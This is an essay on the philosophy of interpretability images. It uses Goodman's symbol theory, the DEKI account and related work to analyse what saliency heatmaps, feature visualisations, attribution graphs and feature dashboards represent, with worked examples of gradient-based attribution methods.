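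More visualisations of the same unit would help, as the extra images for unit 143 did when they suggested fur rather than eyes. But a feature common to all the images might come from the method used to make them. Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, warns that priors, the constraints researchers add to the optimisation, may introduce artefacts, and images made with the same priors could easily share them. The optimisation also builds each visualisation from noise rather than drawing it from the set of photographs that activate the unit. The result is a sample of strong activation in the full sense, but it can be treated only provisionally as a sample of fur.

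### A dog-picture need not be a picture of a dog

Many feature visualisations look like animals, but one that looks like a dog need not denote a dog. Goodman distinguishes what a picture denotes from what kind of picture it is, and the two can vary independently. A caricature of Winston Churchill as a bulldog is a dog-picture, but it denotes Churchill. A lightning bolt can denote the fastest greyhound at the races without being a dog-picture (both examples are in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). The same distinction applies to scientific models. Nguyen and Frigg mention that police in Chicago have used epidemiological models to represent crime.

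A visualisation that everyone describes as a dog's head is therefore a dog-picture, although the optimisation didn't work from a real dog or a photograph of one. If it denotes a unit, it is a dog-picture of a unit, much as the caricature is a dog-picture of a politician. This doesn't settle what the unit responds to, which might be dogs' heads, fur, or two dark spots above a third. The first image for unit 143 was an eye-picture, although the unit seems to respond to fur. Conversely, an image of meaningless swirls might strongly activate a unit that, among ordinary photographs, responds only to dogs.

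Räz discusses polysemantic neurons, which respond to several seemingly unrelated things, such as cats and cars. Suppose the optimisation for such a neuron produces an image with both whiskers and headlights. One could say that the image denotes every input that strongly activates the neuron, just as the dictionary's drawing of an eagle denotes every eagle. There are always such inputs, so on this view the image always denotes something. But this view identifies the inputs only by their effect on the neuron, so it doesn't explain what else they have in common.

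Alternatively, the image might be meant to denote *the* feature that the neuron detects. There is no such feature, so the image would denote nothing, like a drawing of a unicorn or, in an example from Nguyen and Frigg, James Clerk Maxwell's model of the ether. Goodman sometimes treats such pictures as samples of their own kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that he needs an argument for this, because a unicorn-picture is also a painted canvas, and having nothing to denote doesn't make it a sample of unicorn-pictures or of painted canvases.

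It seems best to say that the image denotes the neuron. Researchers normally identify a neuron by its layer and number, not by a feature. The neuron exists whether or not its responses have anything in common, so the image refers to something even when they don't. Anyone who concludes from the image that the neuron detects a single kind of thing, a cat-like car, makes a false claim about a real neuron, which is a more ordinary error than referring to nothing.

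Computer scientists sometimes use "denote" for a different relation. In *Neural Networks and Denotation*, Allen (2021) says that a group of neurons denotes a property if a second model can predict that property from their activations with more than a chosen degree of success. He trained a network to choose which chess piece to move, and then tested whether other models could predict from its activations if White was ahead in material. A linear model was right 77% of the time, but White was ahead on 76% of the boards, so a program that always answered yes would have done almost as well. More complex models reached 81%. Even perfect predictions would establish only a statistical connection between neurons and boards, whereas an image denotes a neuron because people use it to stand for that neuron.

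### The DEKI account

Nguyen and Frigg combine denotation and exemplification in a theory of how scientific models represent, which they think also covers images and maps by and large. Their main example is a shipbuilder who wants to know how much resistance a liner will meet from making waves. She tows a model at a scale of 1:100 and measures the resistance $R_M$. It would be wrong to multiply this by 100. In the nineteenth century the engineer William Froude found that a ship and its model make the same pattern of waves when their speeds $V$ and lengths $L$ satisfy

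$$\frac{V_M}{V_T} = \sqrt{\frac{L_M}{L_T}},$$

where $M$ stands for the model and $T$ for the target. A model at this scale therefore has to travel at a tenth of the liner's speed. The liner's resistance is then

$$R_T = \frac{\Delta_T}{\Delta_M}\, R_M,$$

where $\Delta$ is the amount of water each one displaces. The liner has the same shape as the model and is 100 times as long, so it displaces $100^3$, or a million, times as much water. One newton of wave-making resistance on the model becomes a million newtons on the liner. Nguyen and Frigg call the formula a key, because it converts facts about the model into claims about the target.

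They name the theory DEKI after its four conditions: denotation, exemplification, keying-up and imputation. A model represents a target if and only if

- it denotes the target;
- it exemplifies certain features $Z_1, \dots, Z_m$;
- it comes with a key $K$ that associates these with other features, $K(\{Z_1, \dots, Z_m\}) = \{Y_1, \dots, Y_l\}$;
- its user ascribes, or imputes, at least one of the features $Y_1, \dots, Y_l$ to the target.

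Some objects must be interpreted before they exemplify anything of interest. The economists Phillips and Newlyn built a machine of pipes and tanks that represents an economy only for people who interpret the flow of water as a flow of money. Coloured images can be simpler. Nguyen and Frigg say that the map of the London Underground exemplifies its own colours, and that the key associates red with the Central line. In certain images of fractals, the key associates colours with how fast a mathematical function diverges. Readers do not attribute the colours themselves to the railway or the function.

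The elephant heatmap can be treated in the same way. Assume for simplicity that the photograph is black and white.

The researcher uses the heatmap to denote the classifier's "elephant" logit for inputs close to this photograph, and each coloured point to denote how that logit depends on one pixel. A caption or a practice that readers already know can establish what the heatmap and its points denote, but the colours can't.

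The heatmap has a width in centimetres, a file format and a pattern of colours. In a research article, it exemplifies the pattern, which readers can see and the researcher is pointing out to them.

**Keying-up.** The key for a heatmap has two parts. A colour scale converts colours into attributions. If the software divided every attribution by the largest one before colouring them, red might stand for 1 and yellow for 0.5. Suppose the largest attribution was 0.04. A yellow point then stands for an attribution of 0.02. The other part of the key converts attributions into facts about the classifier, and it depends on how the software calculated them. Here they are the absolute values of the gradient's entries, so for a yellow pixel $i$ with brightness $x_i$,

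$$K(\text{yellow at } i) \;=\; \left|\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}\right| = 0.02.$$

Making the pixel one step brighter would change the logit by about 0.02, but the heatmap doesn't show whether the logit would rise or fall. A colour bar beside the image only shows which attribution each colour represents. If the researcher had instead covered parts of the photograph and recorded the drop in the logit, the colour bar could be identical, but the colours would represent the effect of covering those parts rather than of brightening a pixel.

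**Imputation.** The researcher attributes these sensitivities to the classifier, and may be wrong. If a software bug produced the gradient for "rhinoceros" instead, the heatmap would still represent the "elephant" logit, but inaccurately. Nguyen and Frigg make the same point about a shipbuilder who has no plans and uses an empty barrel as her model. The barrel still represents the ship, though badly.

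The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an argument by Jared Millson and Mark Risjord that DEKI can't distinguish justified inferences about a target from unjustified ones. A safari guide could adopt a key on which red means "part of an elephant is here", and his use of the heatmap would meet all four conditions. Nguyen and Frigg leave users to specify the key, and don't think philosophers can say in advance what it should be. That is sensible, but it doesn't explain why the researcher's key is better than the guide's. The obvious explanation is that the researcher's key interprets the colours as facts about the gradient at each point, which the software used to compute them. The colours match the elephant's position only to the extent that the classifier happens to be sensitive there.

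### Who decides what a unit has learned?

The key for a feature visualisation is harder to complete. The image denotes a unit and may exemplify the texture of fur, and researchers want to impute to the unit the property of responding to fur. No formula connects the texture with that property, as Froude's connects the model with the liner, so a person looks at the image and chooses a word such as "fur".

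Räz argues that this step is unavoidable. His main example is a network trained to classify scenes, such as airfields and hangars. Researchers using a method called network dissection reported that it had learned the concept "airplane" without being given that label. The method finds the region of an image where a neuron is most active and compares it with regions that another program has marked as aeroplanes, trees and so on. That program has a limited set of concepts, so even the best match may be poor. People who inspect the regions themselves aren't limited to those concepts, but they may see an aeroplane where the network is responding to a shiny tube with horizontal bars. Räz connects this with the philosopher W. V. O. Quine's thesis of the indeterminacy of reference, since the same region can have several meanings and pointing at it doesn't single one out.

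Feature visualisation has the advantage of giving the researcher one or a few images instead of a large set of examples. But as Räz points out, someone still has to decide what the image means, and a picture of an aeroplane can also be read as a picture of a shiny tube.

He suggests combining methods that work in different ways, such as feature visualisation and testing with concept activation vectors. To use the second method, a researcher collects examples of a concept and random counterexamples, then finds the direction in a layer's activity that best separates the two groups. This doesn't involve synthesising an image, so if both methods point to aeroplanes, the conclusion is more credible.

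That helps with errors peculiar to one method, but it doesn't solve the problem of the shiny tube. Photographs of aeroplanes are also photographs of shiny tubes, so both methods could agree on "aeroplane" and both be wrong. The examples would have to include tubes that aren't aeroplanes and, if possible, aeroplanes that don't look like tubes. Räz similarly recommends synthetic datasets with labels for intermediate concepts such as textures and body parts. People still choose the labels, so they can test only for alternatives they have thought of, such as a length of polished pipe. The result isn't arbitrary, though, because the unit either responds to the pipe or it doesn't.

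### When an image can be wrong

An image can be accurate or inaccurate only once someone has fixed its target and its key. With the researcher's key, the red on the muddy water is correct if the logit is sensitive to those pixels, but with the safari guide's key it is incorrect regardless of how the classifier behaves.

How a heatmap's accuracy should be measured depends on what the heatmap is meant to represent. An evaluator who scores heatmaps by how much of the red falls inside the outline of the elephant is assuming, perhaps without intending to, that red marks the animal's location. By that measure, a heatmap that faithfully records the classifier's sensitivity to water will score poorly, while a program that ignores the classifier and colours in the nearest large animal will score very well.

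People can disagree about whether a feature visualisation is accurate without noticing that they take it to represent different things. One person takes the eyes in the first image for unit 143 to mean that the unit responds to eyes, and calls the image misleading when the unit turns out not to. Another takes the image to show only one pattern that strongly activates the unit, which makes it accurate even though it contains eyes.

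## Are these images pictures, diagrams or measuring scales?

A colour bar beside a heatmap suggests reading the image like a thermometer, by matching each colour to a number. But a viewer may also study the outlines of the coloured patches, as she would the shapes in a photograph. Which reading is right depends on how many aspects of the image the key covers and how finely it divides them. In *Languages of Art*, Goodman developed a vocabulary for these distinctions and used it to separate pictures from texts, diagrams and measuring instruments without relying on resemblance.

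### Goodman's vocabulary

Goodman defines a symbol scheme as a set of characters and the rules for combining them. A character is a class of marks that count as the same symbol, so every handwritten or printed "a" belongs to one character. A scheme becomes a symbol system when its characters refer to things.

A scheme is disjoint if no mark belongs to more than one character. It is finitely differentiated if people can, in principle, tell which character a mark belongs to. Guczalski (2022), in *The Density of Symbol Systems*, gives the exact condition for finite differentiation. For any two characters $K$ and $K'$, and any mark $m$ that doesn't belong to both, it must be theoretically possible to establish either that $m$ doesn't belong to $K$ or that it doesn't belong to $K'$.

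Goodman's example of a scheme that fails this condition contains only straight lines, and lines that differ in length at all belong to different characters. If a ruler accurate to a tenth of a millimetre measures a line as 30 millimetres, the line could belong to any of the infinitely many characters between 29.9 and 30.1. A more accurate ruler would narrow the range but still leave infinitely many. The scheme is disjoint, because every line has exactly one length, but nobody can determine which character a given line belongs to.

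The same scheme is syntactically dense, which means it has infinitely many characters, ordered so that there is a third between any two. Between 30 and 31 millimetres there is 30.5, between 30 and 30.5 there is 30.25, and so on. A system is semantically dense if the things its symbols refer to can differ as finely as anyone likes. Goodman counts ordinary English as semantically dense because it has an expression for every fraction of a millimetre, even though its letters are easy to tell apart.

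Repleteness depends on how many aspects of an image matter. A drawing by Hokusai might contain the same line as an electrocardiogram, the trace of a patient's heartbeat. In the electrocardiogram, only the distances along and above the axes matter, so a technician can use blue ink or a thicker pen without changing the result. In the drawing, the line's colour, thickness and intensity all matter, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. Repleteness comes in degrees, so for Goodman the difference between pictures and diagrams is also a matter of degree.

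| Symbol | Syntactically dense | Semantically dense | Relatively replete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury thermometer without markings | Yes | Yes | No |
| Digital thermometer | No | No | No |
| English text | No | Yes | No |
| Electrocardiogram | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hokusai's drawing | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A measuring instrument can be either dense or differentiated. Lee (1998), in *Words and pictures*, retells Goodman's example of a pressure gauge. On a bare dial, every position of the needle is a different character. Suppose the manufacturer paints dots around the dial and treats each dot as the centre of a region within which the needle's exact position doesn't matter. The gauge now has a few characters that anyone can tell apart, although the pressure still varies continuously.

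### A heatmap with 49 cells

Software does much the same to attributions when it turns them into colours. Suppose that a heatmap consists of 7 by 7 cells, and that the file stores each cell as one of 256 levels. The number of possible heatmaps is

$$256^{49} = 2^{392} \approx 10^{118}.$$

The scheme has an enormous but finite number of characters, so it can't be dense. In any one cell, there is nothing between level 100 and level 101. The scheme is also finitely differentiated, because a program can read the exact level of every cell from the file. Goodman's definition requires only that someone could establish the difference between two levels in principle, so it doesn't matter that a viewer couldn't distinguish level 100 from level 101 by eye.

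The heatmap may still look continuous, because software often blends neighbouring colours when it stretches the grid over a photograph. The 49 stored levels determine the blended colours, so blending doesn't increase the number of possible heatmaps.

The colours represent attributions, which are continuous, at least in the mathematics. If the scale runs from 0 to 1 in 256 equal steps, each step covers a range of about 0.004, so attributions of 0.500 and 0.501 get the same colour. The system is therefore not semantically dense either. The computer has also rounded each attribution before assigning it a colour. A common 32-bit format allows at most about 4.3 billion different values.

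The key to a heatmap covers position and colour, and perhaps nothing else. If a researcher replaces a red-to-blue scale with shades of grey and changes the colour bar to match, the heatmap still shows the same attributions. It is like the electrocardiogram in this. By Goodman's criteria, the heatmap is a diagram made of measuring scales, rather like 49 digital thermometers arranged in a square.

### The trouble with digital pictures

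The same arithmetic applies to a photograph on a phone. Its pixels have finitely many levels, so it doesn't belong to a dense scheme either. According to Guczalski, this is the counterexample that critics have raised most often to Goodman's claim that a system is representational "only insofar as it is dense". One of them, N. G. E. Harris, made the point in 1973 with pictures made on a typewriter.

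Feature visualisations are also digital. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel and 256 levels per value, is one of $256^{150{,}528}$ possible images. It would be strange to deny that it is a picture merely because the number of possible images is finite.

As Guczalski points out, Goodman tried to accommodate the counterexample in his 1988 essay "Representation Re-presented", though he could have replied that he was proposing a clearer concept of a picture rather than describing the ordinary one. In the essay, Goodman accepts that every picture belongs to some digital schemes. Scholz (1993), in *When Is a Picture?*, quotes the revised principle: "A full scheme is pictorial only if analog, verbal only if digital". "Analog" is Goodman's word for schemes whose characters shade into one another. On this view, a phone photograph functions as a picture when viewers treat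 it as one member of the full scheme of pictures, which includes countless images that no phone could store.

Scholz illustrates how much depends on the viewer with a poster once sold in German bookshops. It contained the text of *The Communist Manifesto*, typed so that the letters formed the head of Karl Marx. The spelling matters only to someone reading the text, and the arrangement of the letters only to someone looking at the portrait. *Current issues in pictorial semiotics. Lecture four* (Sonesson, 2006) reproduces a drawing that is at once a map of France, a picture of a staircase and a diagram of French population statistics, and each reading makes different aspects of the drawing relevant.

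A heatmap also belongs to more than one scheme. The file is one of $256^{49}$ characters in a digital scheme. It is also a rounded version of a character in a scheme where colour varies continuously, since the colour scale $c = f(A)$ is defined for every value of $A$. The choice between these two schemes matters little in practice, because viewers don't read colours to the nearest 256th. Reading the heatmap as a picture matters more, because the viewer will then treat the outlines of the patches as meaningful, although the key doesn't cover them.

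Lee doubts that anyone can identify a full scheme from the marks alone. To find out which marks are interchangeable, we have to look at how people use them, including what people take them to represent. If so, the distinction between pictures and other symbols is not the purely syntactic one Goodman had hoped for. Goodman himself wondered whether "a ghost of likeness" had returned to his distinction. Lee's objection seems right for interpretability images. The same 49 coloured squares could be a heatmap, a quilt pattern or a very blurred photograph of a poppy, and nobody could tell which by inspecting the squares alone.

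### Can anyone put pictures in order?

Guczalski's more basic objection is that density isn't well defined for pictures. Density requires a third character between any two, and "between" makes sense only if the characters have an order. Lengths have an obvious order, but pictures don't. In 1981 the philosopher John Haugeland asked what is between a photograph of Carter and one of Reagan. Goodman's main example for pictures, a series showing men of different heights drawn to the same scale, is really the example of the straight lines again, because the pictures are ordered by length.

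In the first edition of *Languages of Art*, Goodman doesn't specify an order for the characters. But if any order will do, density doesn't imply that characters are hard to tell apart. Fractions written in ordinary numerals are dense when arranged by size, since there is always another between any two, as 5/12 lies between 1/3 and 1/2. Yet nobody confuses the numeral "1/3" with the numeral "1/2". In the second edition, Goodman therefore required that any character lying between two others be harder to distinguish from each of them than they are from each other.

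Guczalski shows that four grey rectangles are enough to make this condition fail:

- A is 100 by 100 centimetres and painted a certain grey.
- B is the same size as A but slightly lighter.
- C is 100 by 105 centimetres and has the lighter grey of B.
- D is the same size as C but has the darker grey of A.

A and C differ in both size and shade, while B differs from each of them in only one respect, so B must lie between A and C. Suppose the order is $A < B < C$. D also differs from A and from C in only one respect, so $A < D < C$. But C differs from B only in size and from D only in shade, so C must lie between B and D, which is impossible because both come before C. The reverse order leads to the same contradiction. The rectangles form a ring, so they can't be arranged in a line that preserves all these relations.

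Leaving some pairs unordered avoids the contradiction. Guczalski tries a rule under which one rectangle comes after another only if it is at least as wide, as tall and as light. But a rectangle of 50 by 100 centimetres and one of 100 by 50 in the same grey then have no order, so nothing can lie between them, and Goodman's definition requires a third character between every two. Guczalski concludes that painting can't be dense in Goodman's sense, because nobody can arrange paintings naturally in a single line.

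Heatmaps have the same problem, even with only two cells. If each cell can be either a slightly darker or a slightly lighter red, the four possible combinations form a ring, as the rectangles do. Even if colours varied without steps, the definition could apply only to the colour of one cell at a time.

Much of Goodman's vocabulary can still be used. Density makes sense for a single aspect that varies along a line, such as the length of a mark, the height of a column of mercury or the shade of one cell. The conclusion about the 7 by 7 heatmap also stands, because a finite set isn't dense under any order. Finite differentiation doesn't involve an order, so nobody could establish the exact character of a painting in which every difference counts. Repleteness requires only that someone can say which aspects count. A looser notion probably also captures what Goodman wanted, namely that for every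 picture there are others as similar to it as anyone likes. This requires a measure of similarity, but the pictures don't have to be ordered along a line.

### Kulvicki's parts

In *Images, Generally Speaking*, Kulvicki looks for a property that pictures share with graphs, radar images and X-rays but not with sentences. His main example is a colour photograph of an art installation. Discarding the hues produces a greyscale photograph, which represents the same installation but not its colours. Blurring the photograph produces an image with less spatial detail, and cropping it produces an image of part of the scene. In each case, ignoring something about the image leaves a readable image with correspondingly less content.

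Unlike pictures, text turns into nonsense when blurred or randomly cropped, as Kulvicki illustrates with an inscription in an engraving by Dürer. A photograph of something chartreuse also represents it as yellow, but the word "chartreuse" has no part that means "yellow".

Kulvicki sums this up as "Parts of images are images of parts". "Part" is meant broadly enough to include the greyscale version of a photograph as well as its left half. The principle holds for a graph of temperature over time, so it doesn't require resemblance. It doesn't require density either, so digital images can satisfy it too. Kulvicki says explicitly that it isn't unique to pictures. It explains what pictures and many diagrams have in common, so something else has to distinguish them.

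Heatmaps mostly satisfy the principle. The left half of one is a heatmap of the left half of the photograph, and a version with only two colours shows which attributions lie above some threshold. Blurring a heatmap is more likely to mislead. Suppose two neighbouring pixels have gradients of +0.02 and −0.02, and the heatmap shows absolute values. Both pixels and the blurred patch that replaces them get the colour for 0.02. That colour correctly shows the average size of the two sensitivities, but a viewer who treats the patch as a single unit may conclude that brightening all of it would change the logit, when the two effects would cancel out.

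Whether a feature visualisation satisfies the principle depends on what we take it to represent. The image for unit 143 satisfies it if we treat the image as a picture of fur, since half of it is a picture of less fur. If we treat it as an image of the unit, it doesn't, because half of the image isn't an image of half of the unit. That half may not even activate the unit strongly.

### Goodman's method applied to scientific images

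In *Parsing pictures*, Meynell (2013) asks whether Goodman's method can determine what scientific images represent. She examines the most careful attempt to apply it that she knows of, by the philosopher Laura Perini, who analysed a chemical diagram, a graph and an electron micrograph.

The method works well for the chemical diagram. Its marks fall into a limited set of characters, and chemists have stipulated what each one means and how they combine. The method works less well for the graph, because its axes are dense and Perini therefore has to classify it as pictorial. A bar chart of small whole numbers would not be pictorial. Meynell finds this counter-intuitive, because neither the graph nor the bar chart looks like a picture of anything. Perini can still state what the graph represents by translating points on its curve into mathematical expressions.

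The method does not work at all for the micrograph, which shows the fine structure of a cell membrane, because it has no separate characters to list and scientists interpret it by recognising shapes. Perini instead relies on how the micrograph was made. Electrons passed through a stained sample, so light areas in the image correspond to unstained areas in the sample. Meynell thinks that this abandons Goodman's approach. People stipulate which marks matter in a diagram but have to discover which ones matter in a micrograph, and that is partly why a micrograph can provide evidence of something new. She adds that macaques and pigeons can recognise things in pictures, and it makes little sense to say that they have learned a convention.

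Meynell prefers John Willats's method. Marks on a page form lines and regions, which stand for the edges and surfaces that make up objects in a scene. A projection system, such as perspective, governs how spatial relations in the scene appear on the page. An image counts as a picture if it can be analysed at all of these levels. The micrograph can be, but the graph can't because its lines aren't the edges of anything. Meynell keeps Goodman's method for analysing what she calls visual languages, such as chemical diagrams, and suggests that some images may need both methods.

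A heatmap laid over a photograph is a good candidate for combining Willats' method with Goodman's. Willats' method suits the photograph, which shows edges and surfaces, while Goodman's suits the colours on top, which have a stipulated scale and don't represent a surface. The combination is easy to misread because both layers contain outlined regions, but only the outlines in the photograph show the edges of objects.

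A feature visualisation passes Willats' test. Viewers see regions of the image for unit 143 as fur or eyes, and Meynell allows that the scene in a picture may be imaginary, so it seems fair to call the image a picture. Viewers will tend to treat it as replete, meaning that hue, texture, position and shading may all matter, though no key establishes that they do.

The comparison with the micrograph only partly helps. In both cases researchers have to discover which aspects of the image matter, but the shapes in a micrograph depend on shapes in the sample, and a unit has no shapes.

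### Displays for language models

Language models work with text, and many of the displays that researchers use to study them don't look like pictures. These displays often show components found by a sparse autoencoder or a similar network. Researchers call these components "features", but they are units in the sense used so far.

An attribution graph is a diagram of how a language model gets from one prompt to one output. *Circuit Tracing* explains that researchers first build a replacement model by swapping some of the original components for units that are easier to interpret. They then trace the steps of its computation. According to the documentation of *circuit-tracer*, a software library for making these graphs, the nodes are units, input tokens (the pieces of text in the prompt), output logits and error nodes. The error nodes account for what the replacement model fails to reproduce.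 Each link represents the direct effect of one node on another.

The main content is therefore in the links. The distance between two nodes on the screen isn't part of the graph as *circuit-tracer* defines it, so a user could drag a node elsewhere without changing what the graph says about the model. Layout can still have meaning, as in Lee's example of a family tree, where lines connect parents to children. If parents are always above their children, height also shows who is an ancestor of whom. If the lines ran in random directions, the tree would still show every parent correctly, but a reader would have to trace several links to find a great-grandmother. Similarly, if an interface places later layers of a model higher up, vertical position shows their order, though the width of a gap may still mean nothing.

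The labels are harder to assess. A graph may contain many units, so researchers group related ones into "supernodes" and name each group. For a prompt asking for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, one supernode might be labelled "Texas". Two researchers could group the same units differently and produce quite different-looking diagrams. *LLMs can annotate attribution graphs* describes this grouping as a slow manual step and uses a language model to automate it. For 100 such questions about capitals, the automated method found a supernode for the intermediate step in 97.

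Meynell remarks that many graphs are interchangeable without their labels, since the same straight line could relate any two quantities. An attribution graph without labels would keep its links and numbers, but a reader could no longer tell that one group of units (a "supernode") related to Texas. A wrong label would therefore mislead readers more than a badly placed node. Researchers can test labels by altering the units and checking whether the output changes as expected from the label. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* reports 45,596 such interventions on Gemma-2-2B, and the labelled supernodes behaved as predicted in all four subject areas tested.

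Even a well-labelled graph is a direct representation only of the replacement model. It represents the original model only as far as the two models agree. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) accordingly says the graphs "(partially)" reveal the steps a model took.

A feature dashboard is a page about a single unit. It typically shows a short verbal label and passages of text that activate the unit, with the relevant words highlighted. Google PAIR, a research group at Google, describes producing a label by collecting the examples that activate a unit and asking a language model what they have in common. Neuronpedia, a public website, lets users search more than 50 million units and other directions.

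In Goodman's terms, the passages are samples and the label is a description. Only the label's spelling matters, not its typeface, so a reader has fewer irrelevant aspects to misinterpret than in a feature visualisation. But a clear label can still describe the unit poorly. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) extracted units from Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet and labelled one of them after the Golden Gate Bridge. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that, by Anthropic's own measure, the text is irrelevant to the bridge in a median case where the unit is active, and compares the label to calling water "the drowning liquid".

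The choice of passages matters for the same reason. The critic notes that Anthropic sampled examples from evenly spaced intervals of activation, rather than from deciles, which contain equal numbers of cases. Suppose activations run from 0 to 10 and 90% of them are below 1. If a dashboard shows one passage from each of ten equal intervals, nine of the ten come from the strongest tenth of cases, whereas a dashboard that shows one passage from each decile has only one from that tenth. A reader who takes the passages as a fair sample of the unit's behaviour would get very different impressions from the two dashboards, although every passage is genuine.

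Maps of feature space show thousands of units at once, each as a dot on a plane. Google PAIR made a map of 16,384 units with UMAP, an algorithm that takes points described by long lists of numbers and places each one on a flat surface, mostly keeping near neighbours close together. Google PAIR presents the map as a way to see how units cluster. Closeness and the labels are therefore meaningful, but the directions "up" and "left" aren't, since rotating the map would preserve every cluster.

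Longer distances are less reliable, and no algorithm could make all of them accurate. At most three points on a plane can be equally far from one another, while a space of 1,000 dimensions allows 1,001. If that many units are all equally unrelated, a flat map has to place some pairs closer together than others, and those differences don't reflect anything in the model. Readers therefore can't compare the distance between two clusters on a feature-space map with the distance between two others, even though it looks more like a map of a country than any of the other displays do.

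## Which aspects of a heatmap carry meaning?

A heatmap's appearance depends on the network, the attribution method and the display software. An aspect of the heatmap reflects the network only if a different network would change it when the method and display stay the same. Several of the most eye-catching aspects fail this test or pass it only partly.

### From the network to the attributions

The simplest attribution is an entry of the gradient. For an input with parts $x_1, x_2, \dots$ and a class score $S$, part $i$ gets

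$$A_i = \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}.$$

Heatmaps of the plain gradient usually look speckled. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, suggest that sharp fluctuations in the gradient cause the speckle. They saw these fluctuations at a single pixel when they moved in tiny steps between two photographs that people can't tell apart. To reduce the speckle, they add random noise to about 50 copies of the photograph and average the gradients. The smoother heatmap shows the network's average sensitivity around the photograph rather than its sensitivity at the photograph itself.

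The gradient also misses inputs whose effect on the score has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of $S = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the gradient is 0, so the heatmap would leave $x$ blank, even though setting $x$ to 0 would lower the score from 1 to 0.

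Some methods multiply the gradient by the input:

$$A_i = x_i\,\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}.$$

In a linear model without a constant term, this is exactly the amount that $x_i$ adds to the score. It doesn't help with the levelled-off example, where the attribution is 2 × 0 = 0.

Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, does help. It requires a baseline $x'$, which is an input that represents the absence of any signal, such as a black image. The software moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies the average by the difference between the two:

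$$A_i = (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

With a baseline of 0, the gradient in the example is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average is 0.5, and multiplying it by 2 gives an attribution of 1. This is the whole change in the score, as it has to be, because integrated gradients always satisfy

$$\sum_i A_i = S(x) - S(x').$$

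The rule, known as completeness, fixes the sum of the attributions but not how to divide it among the inputs. Suppose the score is the smaller of two inputs, $\min(x_1, x_2)$, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3). The score rises by 1. Integrated gradients assign all of this to $x_1$ because it is the smaller input along the whole path. A method from economics changes the inputs from their baseline to their actual values one at a time and averages each input's effect on the score over the possible orders, which gives each input 0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one result over the other seems "somewhat subjective".

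Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, compute attributions at an inner layer, typically the last one whose channels still preserve the layout of the photograph. Let $a^k_{uv}$ be the activation of channel $k$ at position $(u, v)$, and $Z$ the number of positions. Each channel gets a weight, and each position gets a weighted sum of activations, with negative sums replaced by zero:

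$$w_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{u,v}\frac{\partial S}{\partial a^k_{uv}}, \qquad A_{uv} = \max\Big(0,\; \sum_k w_k\,a^k_{uv}\Big).$$

With two channels weighted 2 and −1, a position with activations of 3 and 1 gets an attribution of 5. A position with activations of 1 and 4 gets 0 because its weighted sum, −2, is negative.

Each weight is an average over the whole layer, so a position can have a high attribution even if the logit isn't sensitive to the activations there. Red therefore has a different meaning in a Grad-CAM heatmap than in a gradient heatmap. Selvaraju and colleagues justify removing the negative sums partly because the heatmaps otherwise locate objects less well. This is a good reason if the heatmap is meant to find objects in photographs, but a weaker one if it is meant to describe the network.

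### One score, several hottest inputs

Suppose a classifier has only four inputs and computes

$$S = 3a - 4b + 0.5c + 0.1d.$$

At the input (1, 0, 2, 4) the score is 4.4.

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Gradient | 3 | −4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Absolute gradient divided by its maximum | 0.75 | 1 | 0.125 | 0.025 |
| Gradient times input | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline of ones | 0 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

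In a heatmap of the absolute gradient, b is the hottest input. Multiplying the gradient by the input makes a the hottest and leaves b blank, because b is 0. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros give the same numbers as gradient times input. According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), the two methods match for any model in which multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number.

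If the baseline is all ones instead, b is again the hottest and a is blank. The score at this baseline is −0.4, and the attributions correctly add up to the 4.8 change in score. Most of that change comes from b, since lowering it from 1 to 0 raises the score by 4.

These rows are all correct. The gradient shows how the score responds to small changes in the input, gradient times input shows what each input adds to the score, and integrated gradients show what each input adds relative to a specified baseline.

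Dividing all four weights by ten changes the gradient to (0.3, −0.4, 0.05, 0.01). Dividing its absolute values by the largest still gives 0.75, 1, 0.125 and 0.025, and the normalised version of gradient times input doesn't change either. Neither heatmap shows that the second classifier responds only a tenth as strongly to every input.

The choice of baseline can leave parts of a photographed object out of the heatmap. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) applies integrated gradients with a black baseline to a photograph of a killer whale, and the black parts of the whale get no attribution. The difference $x_i - x_i'$ is zero for a black pixel, so the pixel gets none however much the network relies on it. *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training* (2020) rejects a black baseline for skin cancer images because black is strongly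 associated with melanoma, and the lesions would get almost no attribution.

Every alternative baseline has some drawback. A baseline as different as possible from the photograph contains a lot of information about it, so it hardly represents absence. A blurred copy gives little weight to pixels that resemble their neighbours. Random noise will match the photograph at a few pixels by chance. Averaging over many random baselines reduces that problem, but someone still has to choose the distribution. *Enhancing Visual Feature Attribution via Weighted Integrated Gradients* (2025) notes that black, white, blurred and random baselines often lead to inconsistent explanations. We would expect this inconsistency if each baseline sets up a different comparison, and it doesn't show that any of the heatmaps is wrong.

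### From the attributions to a scale from 0 to 1

Attributions can be positive or negative, so the display must either show the sign or remove it. Smilkov and colleagues found that absolute values gave clearer pictures for ordinary photographs. They suggest that the sign depends on the context. Brightening a dark ball on a bright background may lower the score for "ball", while brightening a white ball on a dark background may raise it, although both balls count as evidence. The sign was informative for handwritten digits, which are always white in their data. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), a benchmark of attribution methods, takes absolute values and rescales every heatmap to between 0 and 1, so its scores depend on where the attributions lie and not on their scale.

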